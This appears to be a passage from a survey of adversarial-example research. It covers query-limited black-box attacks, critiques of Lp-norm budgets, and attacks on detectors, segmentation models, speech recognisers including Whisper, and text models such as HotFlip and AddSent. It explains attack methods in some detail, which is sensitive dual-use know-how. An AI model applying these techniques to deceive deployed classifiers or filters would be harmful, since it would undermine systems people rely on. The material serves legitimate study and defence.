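Each method is the cheapest at one of the three prices, so a single query count isn't enough to determine which attack is best. OPT needs the most queries in the earlier table, but with small steps it needs fewer flagged queries than Sign-OPT or HopSkipJump.

A modified RayS reached 32/255 on the commercial detector with 79 flagged queries instead of 172. In the laboratory, it made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many total queries as the original. The modified HopSkipJump was much less practical under L2, where it cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 but made 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* notes that such attacks can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that the unflagged queries also cost something.

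Even the reduced numbers may be too high. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. Moving towards the boundary in small steps also produces long runs of near-identical images, which stateful detectors look for. An attacker who faces both a filter that bans accounts and a similarity detector therefore has to balance the risk of sending too many flagged queries against the risk of sending too many similar ones.

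### What real attackers do

In the 2022 paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues questioned how often anyone mounts such attacks. They brought together researchers from industry and universities and could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients to craft adversarial examples, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

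*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders don't have these systems' gradients and can't freely query them. Features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one separately. The paper considers the most practical attacks to be blind changes, which require neither queries nor knowledge of the model. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks place a heavy burden on operators for little benefit.

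Early spammers got past filters without computing gradients, which supports this view. But a lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody uses optimised attacks. A company that catches an altered file usually can't tell how the attacker chose the changes, and it may never notice the files that get through.

An attacker can also search effectively without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that such an attacker would try random changes and keep the best one at each step. Square Attack works much like this on images, and it beat gradient attacks on some defended models.

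Cox and Bunzel consider black-box attacks more realistic than white-box ones, but argue that no company can test its model against every possible attack. This is a good reason to study the strongest attacker, since a model that is robust to a white-box attacker is also robust to weaker ones. The model may also not stay secret, and the detector of Chen and colleagues stops being useful once an attacker has its weights. Evidence about real attackers can help a company decide which attacks to stop first, but it can't show how robust the model is.

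## Small norms as the measure of harm, and attacks that leave them behind

Most of the image attacks described so far limit the size of the perturbation, measured in some Lp norm. The inputs within that limit form an Lp ball around the original image. The limit is a substitute for human judgment, and it assumes that a person would give every image in the ball the same label as the original.

### The case for Lp balls

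A program can check exactly whether a perturbation stays within a norm bound, so researchers can compare attacks and defences under the same rule. Norms also make it possible to prove, for some networks, that no perturbation within the bound changes the answer. And any reliable model should at least withstand perturbations within a small bound.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argues for L-infinity in particular. Leaving out the 1s, he found that the closest pair of MNIST digits from different classes under L1 was a 7 and a 9. They differ in 91 pixels and are only 3.21 apart in L2, but their L-infinity distance is 0.996, almost the full range from black to white. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 therefore can't swap one for the other, but can add noise that changes all 784 pixels by 0.3, which has an L2 length of 8.4 and leaves the digit readable.

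The usual L-infinity budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 budget goes back at least to the 2017 tests by Mądry and colleagues. Goodfellow and colleagues had justified the norm on the grounds that digital images round their colour values, so small enough changes disappear. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this "a reasonable but arbitrary choice". The argument covers only changes smaller than one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so it can't justify a budget of eight steps.

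Outside images, a norm may be unrelated to perception. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes norms in such domains as a somewhat arbitrary limit on what the attacker can do.

### Near in the norm, far to the eye

Images that look alike can be far apart in every norm. If a picture consists of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black stripe white and every white stripe black. This is the largest change possible, but the picture looks almost the same. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes a less extreme case, in which two CIFAR-10 photographs fooled a network after a slight rotation and shift. The altered images were at least 15.83 from the originals in L2, where the maximum is 55.43, and at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each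 had changed.

This shows that a small ball leaves out some harmless changes, which is acceptable if the ball is only a minimum standard. It would be more serious if the ball contained images that people no longer recognise. Sharif and colleagues tested this by asking 399 people to label images. One group saw originals, another saw adversarial examples made to fool only a network, and a third saw images made to fool people as well. The table gives the average percentage of correct labels.

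| Images and size of change | Originals | Made to fool the network | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4% to 5% of pixels | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity distance of 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

A researcher made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor. For the CIFAR-10 images, the attack lowered the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure of perceived image quality.

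These distances are larger than the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. A change of 0.1 is about three times that budget, and no perturbation within it can be longer than 1.74 in L2. Sharif and colleagues accept that it might be impossible to fool people at smaller distances. They also stress that their results don't mean earlier adversarial examples were visible, because ordinary attacks don't search for images that mislead people.

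### When the class changes but the answer does not

A model that gives the same answer throughout a ball will be wrong on any image in it that has a different true class. Researchers call such images invariance-based adversarial examples, following work by Jacobsen and colleagues in 2019. That work allowed changes of any size and examined a network's internal features, while *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) limited the size of the changes and examined the final answer.

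They argue that no single budget can prevent both kinds of error. Suppose a handwritten 3 becomes a 5 after a change of length 5, but remains a 3 after a different change of length 8. A model robust only up to length 4 may get the second image wrong, while a model robust up to length 8 must call both images a 3, which is wrong for the first. A better distance would always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But anyone who had such a distance could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest known example, so finding it is as hard as solving the classification task.

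Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, their program rotated and shifted training images of other classes, chose the one closest to the test digit, and moved the digit towards that image within the budget. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The automatic attack succeeded on 55% of digits under L0, changing about 26 pixels on average. Under L-infinity, it succeeded on 21% at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. At 0.4, 88% of the handmade examples succeeded.

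Robust networks did worse than an undefended one on the successful examples. At a budget of 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people's new labels on 33% of the images, while a network trained with PGD at that budget agreed on none. The comparison uses only 21 images, but the pattern was the same at 0.4 and under the L0 norm.

Another network came with a proof that it classifies at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's on only 63%. On the handmade examples, they matched on 12%. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original labels remain correct.

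Such a network can still do well on ordinary test digits because MNIST contains patterns that remain after large perturbations but don't define the class. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps identify an 8 in MNIST, although people can write an 8 with thin strokes. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks' labels closer to people's, but the networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

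Budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 may be too large for MNIST, and smaller ones reduce the problem, but even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these examples than undefended networks.

### Unrecognisable images at the standard budget

The same problem has appeared in colour photographs at the standard budget. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They examined the 2,629 test images that the network got wrong. Three members of the research team and the general-purpose AI model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

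By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, and the pictures seemed to show an object of the wrong class. The others showed no clear object. Assuming people would have labelled the remaining 7,371 test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%. Removing the invalid images raises that estimate to 96.46% and the network's accuracy to 79.49%.

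Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas that predict robustness from network size and the amount and quality of training data. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, close to the human estimate. This agreement could be partly luck, because the human estimate rests on three people who worked on the study. They also appear to have mislabelled about a tenth of the same images before the attack, so the attack probably did not spoil all 727.

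At a budget of 8/255, about 93% of the test images remain valid, and the network scores well below the human estimate even when the invalid images are excluded. The benchmark therefore still measures a real weakness, but a score of 100% is unrealistic.

### Attackers who don't need small changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that most defence papers assume an attacker who has little in common with real ones. They distinguish five limits on what the attacker can submit:

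- a given input with changes that nobody can detect;
- a given input with any changes that preserve its content;
- any input that would not look suspicious;
- any input that contains what the attacker needs, such as working malware;
- any input at all.

The standard Lp attack approximates the first, but many real attackers face one of the others. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright detector. The viewers want the stream to work, so they will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues note that people already use these tricks.

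They still see value in work on small perturbations. In a passage that Boing Boing's *hot dog or not* (2019) quotes, they say that errors found by an optimising adversary are still errors and worth removing if possible. They want researchers to present such work as a contribution to machine learning in general, and to base security claims on realistic attackers. Goodfellow, who had promoted the L-infinity norm, co-wrote the paper.

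### Rotations, shifts and warps

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, replaced the norm with limits on rotation and shift. Their attacker may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its width and height, or three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker chooses only the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, so it can try a grid of 5 × 5 shifts and 31 angles (775 combinations) using only the model's outputs.

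The grid search reduced accuracy from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Gradient attacks were much less effective, because the loss has many poor local maxima as the angle and position change. Their success inside an L-infinity ball therefore doesn't carry over to rotations.

Adding random rotations and shifts to the training data largely solved the problem on MNIST but helped little on the other two datasets. Engstrom and colleagues did better by trying ten random transformations of each training image and training on the worst. At test time, they also took a majority vote over the model's predictions on several transformed copies of the image. Their best ImageNet model kept 56% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 34% for a model trained in the ordinary way with random transformations.

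The study relies on the limits themselves to keep the images recognisable. That is reasonable for most photographs, although a rotation of 30 degrees is easy to see.

Xiao and colleagues described a more flexible attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018). The attacker uses gradients to choose a separate movement for each pixel, but the movements must vary smoothly across the image, so shapes bend slightly without breaking up. According to Engstrom and colleagues, such attacks also fool networks trained against L-infinity perturbations.

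### Measuring what people see

Differences in red, green and blue values are a poor guide to how different two colours look. In *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Bassett, Graves and Reilly (2020) draw three crosses on a blue background, each differing from it by 0.2 in one of the three values. All three changes have the same Lp norm. In CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match perceived differences, the crosses are 3.04, 17.23 and 76.94 from the background.

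Their attack limits each pixel's CIELAB change to a budget α. It resembles FGSM, but moves each pixel by α along that pixel's own gradient in CIELAB space. A second version multiplies α by the output of an edge detector, which is near 0 in smooth areas and near 1 at edges, because people notice changes most easily against a smooth background. Inception v3 classified one altered photograph of a tank as "amphibious vehicle" with 98.7% confidence. How well the limit works depends on how well CIELAB predicts what people see, and it applies to each pixel separately, so it can't guarantee that the whole picture keeps its meaning.

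The Wasserstein distance instead measures the least work needed to turn one image into another by moving brightness between pixels. Moving one white pixel one place on a black background gives a distance of 1, and moving it ten places gives a distance of 10. The L2 distance is 1.41 in both cases, because one pixel turns black and another turns white. A small Wasserstein bound therefore allows slight shifts that an Lp bound would exclude.

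Measures of perceived similarity also have faults. Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM, whose maximum is 1, was only 0.36 for a photograph of a horse and a slightly rotated copy. It was 0.95 for two portraits in which they had swapped the faces of Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, but 0.87 for a portrait and a noisy copy. Other measures compare a trained network's internal features instead of pixels. But small adversarial changes can alter those features greatly, so these measures may share the weakness they are supposed to help test.

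*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses human judgments instead of the L1 norm to guide an evolutionary search that proposes altered images. This needs no formula for measuring the alterations, but every attack takes human effort.

### Images made by generative models

An attacker can also start without an original image. In 2018, Song and colleagues proposed constructing adversarial examples with generative models. The attacker has the model generate pictures of one class and searches for a picture that the victim classifier assigns to another. With no original to measure distance from, someone has to check that the picture shows the intended class. That same year, researchers proposed a contest in which an attacker could submit any image that was unambiguously a bird or a bicycle, and a defender lost if their classifier gave a confident wrong answer.

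More recent attacks use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. At some of these steps, the attacker pushes the image along the victim's gradient towards a target class. A strong push can damage the object the picture is supposed to show. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (September 2026), Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues add a second, less prominent object that they call a carrier.

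The push has a fixed total size, so the more of it falls on a carrier, the less is left for the main subject. Suppose the gradient has length 3 on the subject and 4 on the rest of the picture, for a total length of √(9 + 16) = 5. The subject's part is 3/5 of the total. If a carrier adds a part of length 12, the total rises to √(25 + 144) = 13 and the subject's part falls to 3/13.

The researchers combined 20 subjects, such as a particular dog or teapot, with 30 ImageNet target classes. The table gives success rates in per cent. For other models, an attack succeeds if the target is among the five highest-scoring classes. The last column shows how similar the subject's features are before and after the attack, with 1 meaning identical.

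| Attack | ResNet-50, target ranked first | Other models, target in top five | Subject similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carrier | 93.3 | 2.2 | 0.953 |
| Pasted subject, carrier of another class | 96.5 | 7.2 | 0.986 |
| Pasted subject, carrier of the target class | 98.0 | 34.2 | 0.985 |
| Repainted background, carrier of another class | 95.0 | 3.0 | 0.980 |
| Repainted background, carrier of the target class | 99.7 | 52.1 | 0.981 |

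Transfer rates are highest for pictures that contain an object of the target class. If a picture shows a dog with a fire engine behind it, a classifier that labels it "fire engine" isn't clearly wrong. On ResNet-50, the attack itself causes most of the successes, since it succeeds almost as often when the target was not among that network's top five predictions beforehand. The other models may be correctly recognizing the second object in some of the cases counted as transfer.

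In the human test, three people chose the main subject of each picture from four labels, and the majority chose the original subject in 5,398 of 5,400 cases. This shows that the subject remained prominent, but not that the target label was false. The carriers of other classes give a cleaner test, and the attack transfers poorly with them.

### Does robustness to one attack help against another?

Robustness to attacks under one Lp norm carries over to other Lp norms to some extent. *Adversarial examples and where to find them* reports that training against L-infinity attacks is surprisingly effective under other norms. But Square Attack, with its perturbations limited in L2 norm, fooled Mądry and colleagues' L-infinity-trained MNIST network on most images. Training against several norms at once can also make a network look more robust than it is. An MNIST network trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity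 gradient attacks seemed to resist all three, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%.

Robustness carries over less well to other kinds of change. Engstrom and colleagues found that resistance to L-infinity perturbations and resistance to rotations and shifts were largely independent, and that combining the two attacks did more damage than either alone. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that defending against any single, easily defined type of perturbation is probably not enough. Tramèr and colleagues cite 2019 studies by Kang and others in which greater robustness to one norm reduced robustness to other small changes. A defence tested against one type of perturbation therefore needs separate tests against the others an attacker might use.

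### Perturbations that also mislead people

Adversarial perturbations can also affect human choices. Elsayed and colleagues showed in 2018 that images made to fool ordinary networks could mislead people who had little time to look. Sharif and colleagues point out that these perturbations were larger than those in most attacks. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues misled people with small L2 changes to ImageNet photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues report that extra viewing time may not help people identify the right class in such images.

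The effect was stronger when the attacked network was already robust. Changes that mean nothing to a person can fool an undefended network, but fooling a robust one more often requires changing what the picture appears to show. As networks become more robust, a growing share of the adversarial examples that still fool them may therefore also fool people.

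## Object detectors, segmentation and speech recognition

An image classifier outputs one label per picture, but an object detector outputs a list of labelled boxes, a segmentation model labels every pixel, and a speech recogniser outputs a sentence. A single perturbation has to change many outputs to fool any of these last three models completely, and an adjustment that changes some outputs may undo progress on others.

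### How a detector arrives at its boxes

YOLO-v3, a widely used detector, lays grids of 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells over the picture and predicts three boxes per cell, or 10,647 in all. Each box has a position, a size, an "objectness" score for whether it contains any object, and a probability for every class. The detector discards boxes with low confidence, but many of the rest surround the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates, one class at a time:

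1. Keep the box with the highest confidence.
2. Discard every other box that overlaps it too much.
3. Repeat with the boxes that are left.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two 10 × 10 boxes offset horizontally by 2 share 80 units and cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, non-maximum suppression would discard the box with the lower confidence score.

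YOLO locates and classifies objects in one pass. Faster R-CNN, another common detector, works in two stages. A proposal network picks out regions that may contain an object, and a second network classifies each region and adjusts its bounding box.

The standard score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, researchers rank the detections by confidence and average the precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) over evenly spaced levels of recall (the share of real objects found). They then average the results over all classes.

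### Attacking every proposal at once

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treat each proposal or pixel as a separate target with its own true label lₙ, and give it a random wrong label l′ₙ. Their dense adversary generation attack (DAG) lowers

Σ [score of lₙ − score of l′ₙ],

where the sum runs over the targets that the model still gets right. Each step follows the gradient of this sum, rescaled so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. The attack stops when no correct target is left, or after 150 steps for detection and 200 for segmentation.

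In detection, unlike segmentation, the perturbation also changes the region proposals, so the detector may classify new proposals correctly even after the attack has fooled all the old ones. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the IoU threshold at which the proposal network removes duplicates from 0.70 to 0.90 while computing the attack. This increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000, so most new proposals lay within a few pixels of one the attack had covered.

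The table gives mAP for the detectors and mean IoU for the segmentation networks, both in per cent. For segmentation, IoU compares the pixels a model assigns to a class with those that belong to it. The last column shows the effect of the same perturbations after their rows or columns are shuffled.

| Network | Task | Unaltered | Attacked | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | detection | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
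| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | detection | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| FCN, AlexNet | segmentation | 48.04 | 3.98 | 48.04 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | segmentation | 65.49 | 4.09 | 65.47 |

The shuffled perturbations were as large as the originals but had almost no effect, so the damage comes from the pattern of the original perturbations. The root-mean-square change per pixel was less than 1 on the 0–255 scale.

Perturbations transferred well between detectors of the same design and poorly between different designs. Those made for the ZFNet detector lowered the mean average precision (mAP) of another ZFNet detector, trained on more data, from 61.07% to 22.15%, but lowered that of the VGG-16 detector only from 69.14% to 66.01%. A shared design helped transfer more than a shared task did. On a smaller set of images, perturbations made for the VGG-16 segmentation network lowered the VGG-16 detector's mAP from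 68.88% to 56.33%, while those made for the ZFNet detector lowered it only to 66.63%.

### Making objects vanish, change or appear

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes TOG, a family of attacks that, unlike DAG, let the attacker choose what kind of error the detector makes. They all run PGD on parts of the detector's training loss, which has separate terms for objectness, box position and class.

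- **To make objects vanish**, the attack computes the objectness loss as if the picture were empty and lowers it.
- **To invent objects**, it raises the same loss, so that boxes around nothing gain high objectness scores.
- **To change a label**, it keeps the original boxes as the desired answer, replaces their labels, and lowers the loss. In one example the detector calls a stop sign an umbrella and still finds the car beside it.

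DAG needs a proposal network, so it can't directly attack one-pass detectors. *TOG* (2020) introduced the TOG attacks, which can target these detectors directly, and tested them on two, YOLO and SSD.

An attacker can also target the duplicate removal. NMS follows fixed rules and has no useful gradient, but the boxes that enter it do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, raise the confidence of all boxes and shrink them. If the two 10 × 10 boxes above shrink to 2 × 2 around the same centres, they no longer overlap and NMS keeps both. The cheapest version of their loss averages

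(confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)²

over the boxes of the attacked classes. The search itself is that of the Carlini and Wagner image attack. Daedalus raised the share of false detections to 99.9% and cut mAP to zero.

Wang and colleagues also found that 1,561 of 1,696 detection projects on GitHub relied on one of seven models, and many loaded the same published weights. An attacker who doesn't know which weights a victim uses may therefore already have a copy of them.

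### Why fooled pixels get in the way

A segmentation model's training loss is the average cross-entropy loss over all pixels. Plain PGD raises this average, which is a poor goal for segmentation. If p is the probability of a pixel's true class, the derivative of its loss with respect to that class's score has size 1 − p. This is 0.1 for a correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9 and 0.99 for a misclassified pixel with p = 0.01. If both scores respond equally to changes in the image, the misclassified pixel has about ten times as much influence on the next step, although changing it further gains the attacker nothing.

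DAG ignores pixels that are already misclassified, so later steps can make them correct again. The published version of DAG continues until every pixel is misclassified. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attacks for Semantic Segmentation* (2022) points out that this rarely happens on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, even after hundreds of steps, and that DAG's released code stops once 99% of pixels are misclassified.

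Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, change the weights during the attack. Correct pixels get weight 1 − λ and fooled ones get λ, with

λ = (t − 1)/2T

at step t of T. In a run of 100 steps, the first step ignores fooled pixels, step 51 gives them a third of the weight of correct ones, and the last step treats both almost equally. The attack thus fools new pixels early and holds on to them late.

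*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) introduces SEA, an ensemble of attacks that use three different losses. The first is cross-entropy on correctly classified pixels only. The second also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The third is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label. Its gradient approaches zero as the predicted probability of the true class does, so confidently misclassified pixels have little effect on the attack even without an explicit mask. Because the search sometimes got stuck, SEA starts with twice the allowed perturbation size and reduces it in two stages.

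### What happened to the robust segmentation models

The measured robustness of DDC-AT, an early form of adversarial training for segmentation, depends heavily on the attack used to test it. The table gives the mean IoU, in per cent, of a DDC-AT model on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs, under attacks with a budget of 8/255. Without an attack, the model scores about 76%. CosPGD, another segmentation attack, combines cross-entropy with cosine similarity.

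| Attack | Tested by | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | Gu and colleagues | 28.5 |
| PGD, 100 steps | Gu and colleagues | 10.5 |
| CosPGD, 300 steps | Croce and colleagues | 3.2 |
| SegPGD, 300 steps | Croce and colleagues | 1.3 |
| SEA, three runs of 300 steps | Croce and colleagues | 0.0 |

The two groups prepared the images differently, so small differences between their results are not meaningful. But SEA also cut the model's pixel accuracy to 0.2% at a quarter of the budget.

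Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most damaging result. The accuracy of DDC-AT models again fell to almost zero, as did that of models they trained with SegPGD using its designers' recipe, which leaves half of each training batch unaltered. Training on altered images alone gave a DeepLabv3 model 48.0% pixel accuracy under attack on PASCAL VOC, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 91.8% to 79.4%. The 48.0% overstates the model's robustness, because background makes up 74% of the pixels and the model was right on only 9.5% of the rest.

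The models of Croce and colleagues, who start adversarial training from an ImageNet classifier that is already robust, did much better. Their larger PASCAL VOC model kept 71.0% pixel accuracy under SEA and 70.6% under the ten attacks together.

That result hides a weakness with small objects. If one picture contains a bird of 100,000 pixels, another contains a bird of 1,000, and an attack erases only the small one, the IoU for birds is 99% when the pixels of both pictures are pooled, as in most papers, but 50% when the two pictures' scores are averaged. Under attack, the smaller model of Croce and colleagues had a pooled mean IoU of 32.8%. Its per-image average, excluding the background, fell from 42.3% without an attack to 7.3% with one. Halmosi and colleagues found pictures in which the attack erased the small birds but not the large one.

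No single attack was best throughout. On one DDC-AT model for Cityscapes, DAG with small steps reduced per-image mean IoU to 45.3%, while an attack based on cosine similarity reduced it to 0.6%. SEA lacks a gradient-free component like AutoAttack's Square Attack, so it may overestimate the robustness of models with masked gradients. The benchmark *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) lists SegPGD and CosPGD as its state-of-the-art attacks. SEA was much stronger than both, so measuring robustness with those two alone probably overestimates it.

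### Forcing a transcript

Attacks on speech recognisers also have to deal with timing. DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, outputs probabilities for each letter, the space and a "blank" symbol 50 times a second. It turns these into text by merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks. The attacker knows the target sentence but not when each letter should occur in the audio, and one wrong letter spoils the result.

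DeepSpeech's training loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), doesn't require choosing a single alignment. It adds up the probabilities of all alignments that produce the desired text and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. For example, the target might be "a" over two moments, with "a" having probability 0.6 at the first and 0.5 at the second, and the blank having the rest. The alignments "a, a", "a, blank" and "blank, a" then have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so the total is 0.8 and the loss is 0.22.

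In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner minimised this loss plus the squared L2 size of the perturbation, under a limit on its loudness. They measured loudness in decibels, as the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the recording, and lowered the limit each time the attack succeeded. The attack succeeded for all ten target phrases tried on each of 100 recordings, at an average loudness of −31 dB, which corresponds to a perturbation peak under 3% of the recording's.

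CTC loss has the same fault as the average pixel loss, since minimizing it keeps raising the scores of letters that the model already outputs. Carlini and Wagner therefore fixed the alignment found by their first attack and switched to a margin loss that ignores each letter once it has the highest score by the required margin. This lowered the average distortion to −38 dB. None of these examples worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

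Decibels are a crude guide to what people hear, because a loud sound masks quieter ones at nearby frequencies. Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, computed the masking threshold at each frequency and moment and penalised only the part of the perturbation above it. They made Lingvo, a recogniser from Google, transcribe full sentences that they had chosen. They also made examples that still worked under simulated room echoes, which is an easier test than playback in a real room.

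#### Speaker recognition and Whisper

Speaker recognition is closer to image classification, because the system compares one score per voice with a threshold. *Who is Real Bob?* (2019) describes FakeBob, which estimates the threshold and the gradient from the scores, using NES. The paper reports a 99% success rate for targeted attacks on open-source and commercial systems.

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, was trained on far more audio than DeepSpeech, but this did not protect it from white-box attacks. In *There Is More Than One Kind of Robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) made it transcribe sentences of their choice by adding perturbations 35 to 45 dB quieter than the speech. Whisper generates text one token at a time until it produces an end-of-text token. *Muting Whisper* (2024) presents a universal perturbation, a learned 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper produce this token first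 when the sound is added to the start of a recording. The resulting transcript was empty for more than 97% of speech samples.

#### Why targeted audio rarely transfers

Making a different recogniser output a chosen sentence is much harder, because every letter has to transfer. If each of 20 letters did so independently with a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence would transfer only 12% of the time. Recognisers also differ in how they convert sound into features and divide text into units, so an alignment that works for one may not exist in another. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) tested the stages of a recogniser separately and found that the sound features, recurrent layers, vocabulary and output length all affect transfer.

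Olivier and Raj, in *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), found that targeted examples do transfer between recognisers that first learn from unlabelled speech, such as Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. The transferred examples reached up to 80% accuracy with noise 30 dB below the speech.

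## Text, graphs and tables

Pixels and sound samples can change by tiny amounts, but a letter, a link between two people or a table entry such as "married" cannot. A gradient step like those used on images would turn the letter "d" into a blend of several letters, which is not a valid character. Attacks on such data therefore usually search a set of allowed edits, using gradients or scores to choose among them. The edited input must also remain valid and keep its meaning. Keeping the norm of the change small usually ensures this for a photograph, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

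### Swapping characters

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing one character with another. Their classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Replacing a with b moves the 1 from one entry to another, so the loss changes by about

∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

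where x_a and x_b are the entries for the two characters at that position. Suppose the current letter is "d" and the derivatives are 0.2 for "d", 0.5 for "x" and 0.9 for "P". Changing "d" to "P" should then raise the loss by 0.7, and changing it to "x" by 0.3. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every swap at every position. With 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, testing each swap separately would take 13,800 forward passes.

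A swap is a large change, so the linear estimate can be wrong. HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each edit and keeps several promising sequences of edits at once, a method called beam search. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, since the rest of the word shifts by one place.

Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about Soweto made a news classifier switch its label from "World" to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. When HotFlip could edit up to 10% of the characters, it made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of articles, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic. The edits hardly affected people, whose median accuracy was 85.7% on the altered articles and 87.5% on the originals.

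Character-level models are fragile partly because they compute a representation for any string of letters. When one inserted character turned "past" into "pas!t", the model's representation of it was closest to that of "pasturing". A word-level model would treat "pas!t" as an unknown word. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a word-level sentiment classifier, they replaced words only with others that had a similar meaning and the same part of speech. One or two replacements fooled the classifier on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly.

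Training the character-level model on HotFlip's swaps reduced the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%. Training it with noise added to the numbers that represent each character reduced the rate only to 87.4%. The noisy numbers don't correspond to any real text.

### Distracting sentences

An attacker can also leave the original text alone and add to it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models that answer a question by selecting words from a Wikipedia paragraph. Their main attack, AddSent, builds a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it:

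1. Change key words in the question. For instance, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, here that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution.
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and remove any sentence that contradicts the true answer.
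5. Try the remaining sentences at the end of the paragraph and keep the one that leads to the model's worst answer.

Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Their attack lowered the average across sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. Adding one of the approved sentences at random, without querying the model, still lowered one leading model's score from 80.0 to 46.9. Another version searched for ten words, grammatical or not, that confused the model, and lowered the average for four models from 75.7 to 6.7.

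People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under AddSent, but only to 89.2 when a random approved sentence was used. Much of the larger drop occurs because AddSent uses the worst result from up to five versions, which also captures people's ordinary mistakes.

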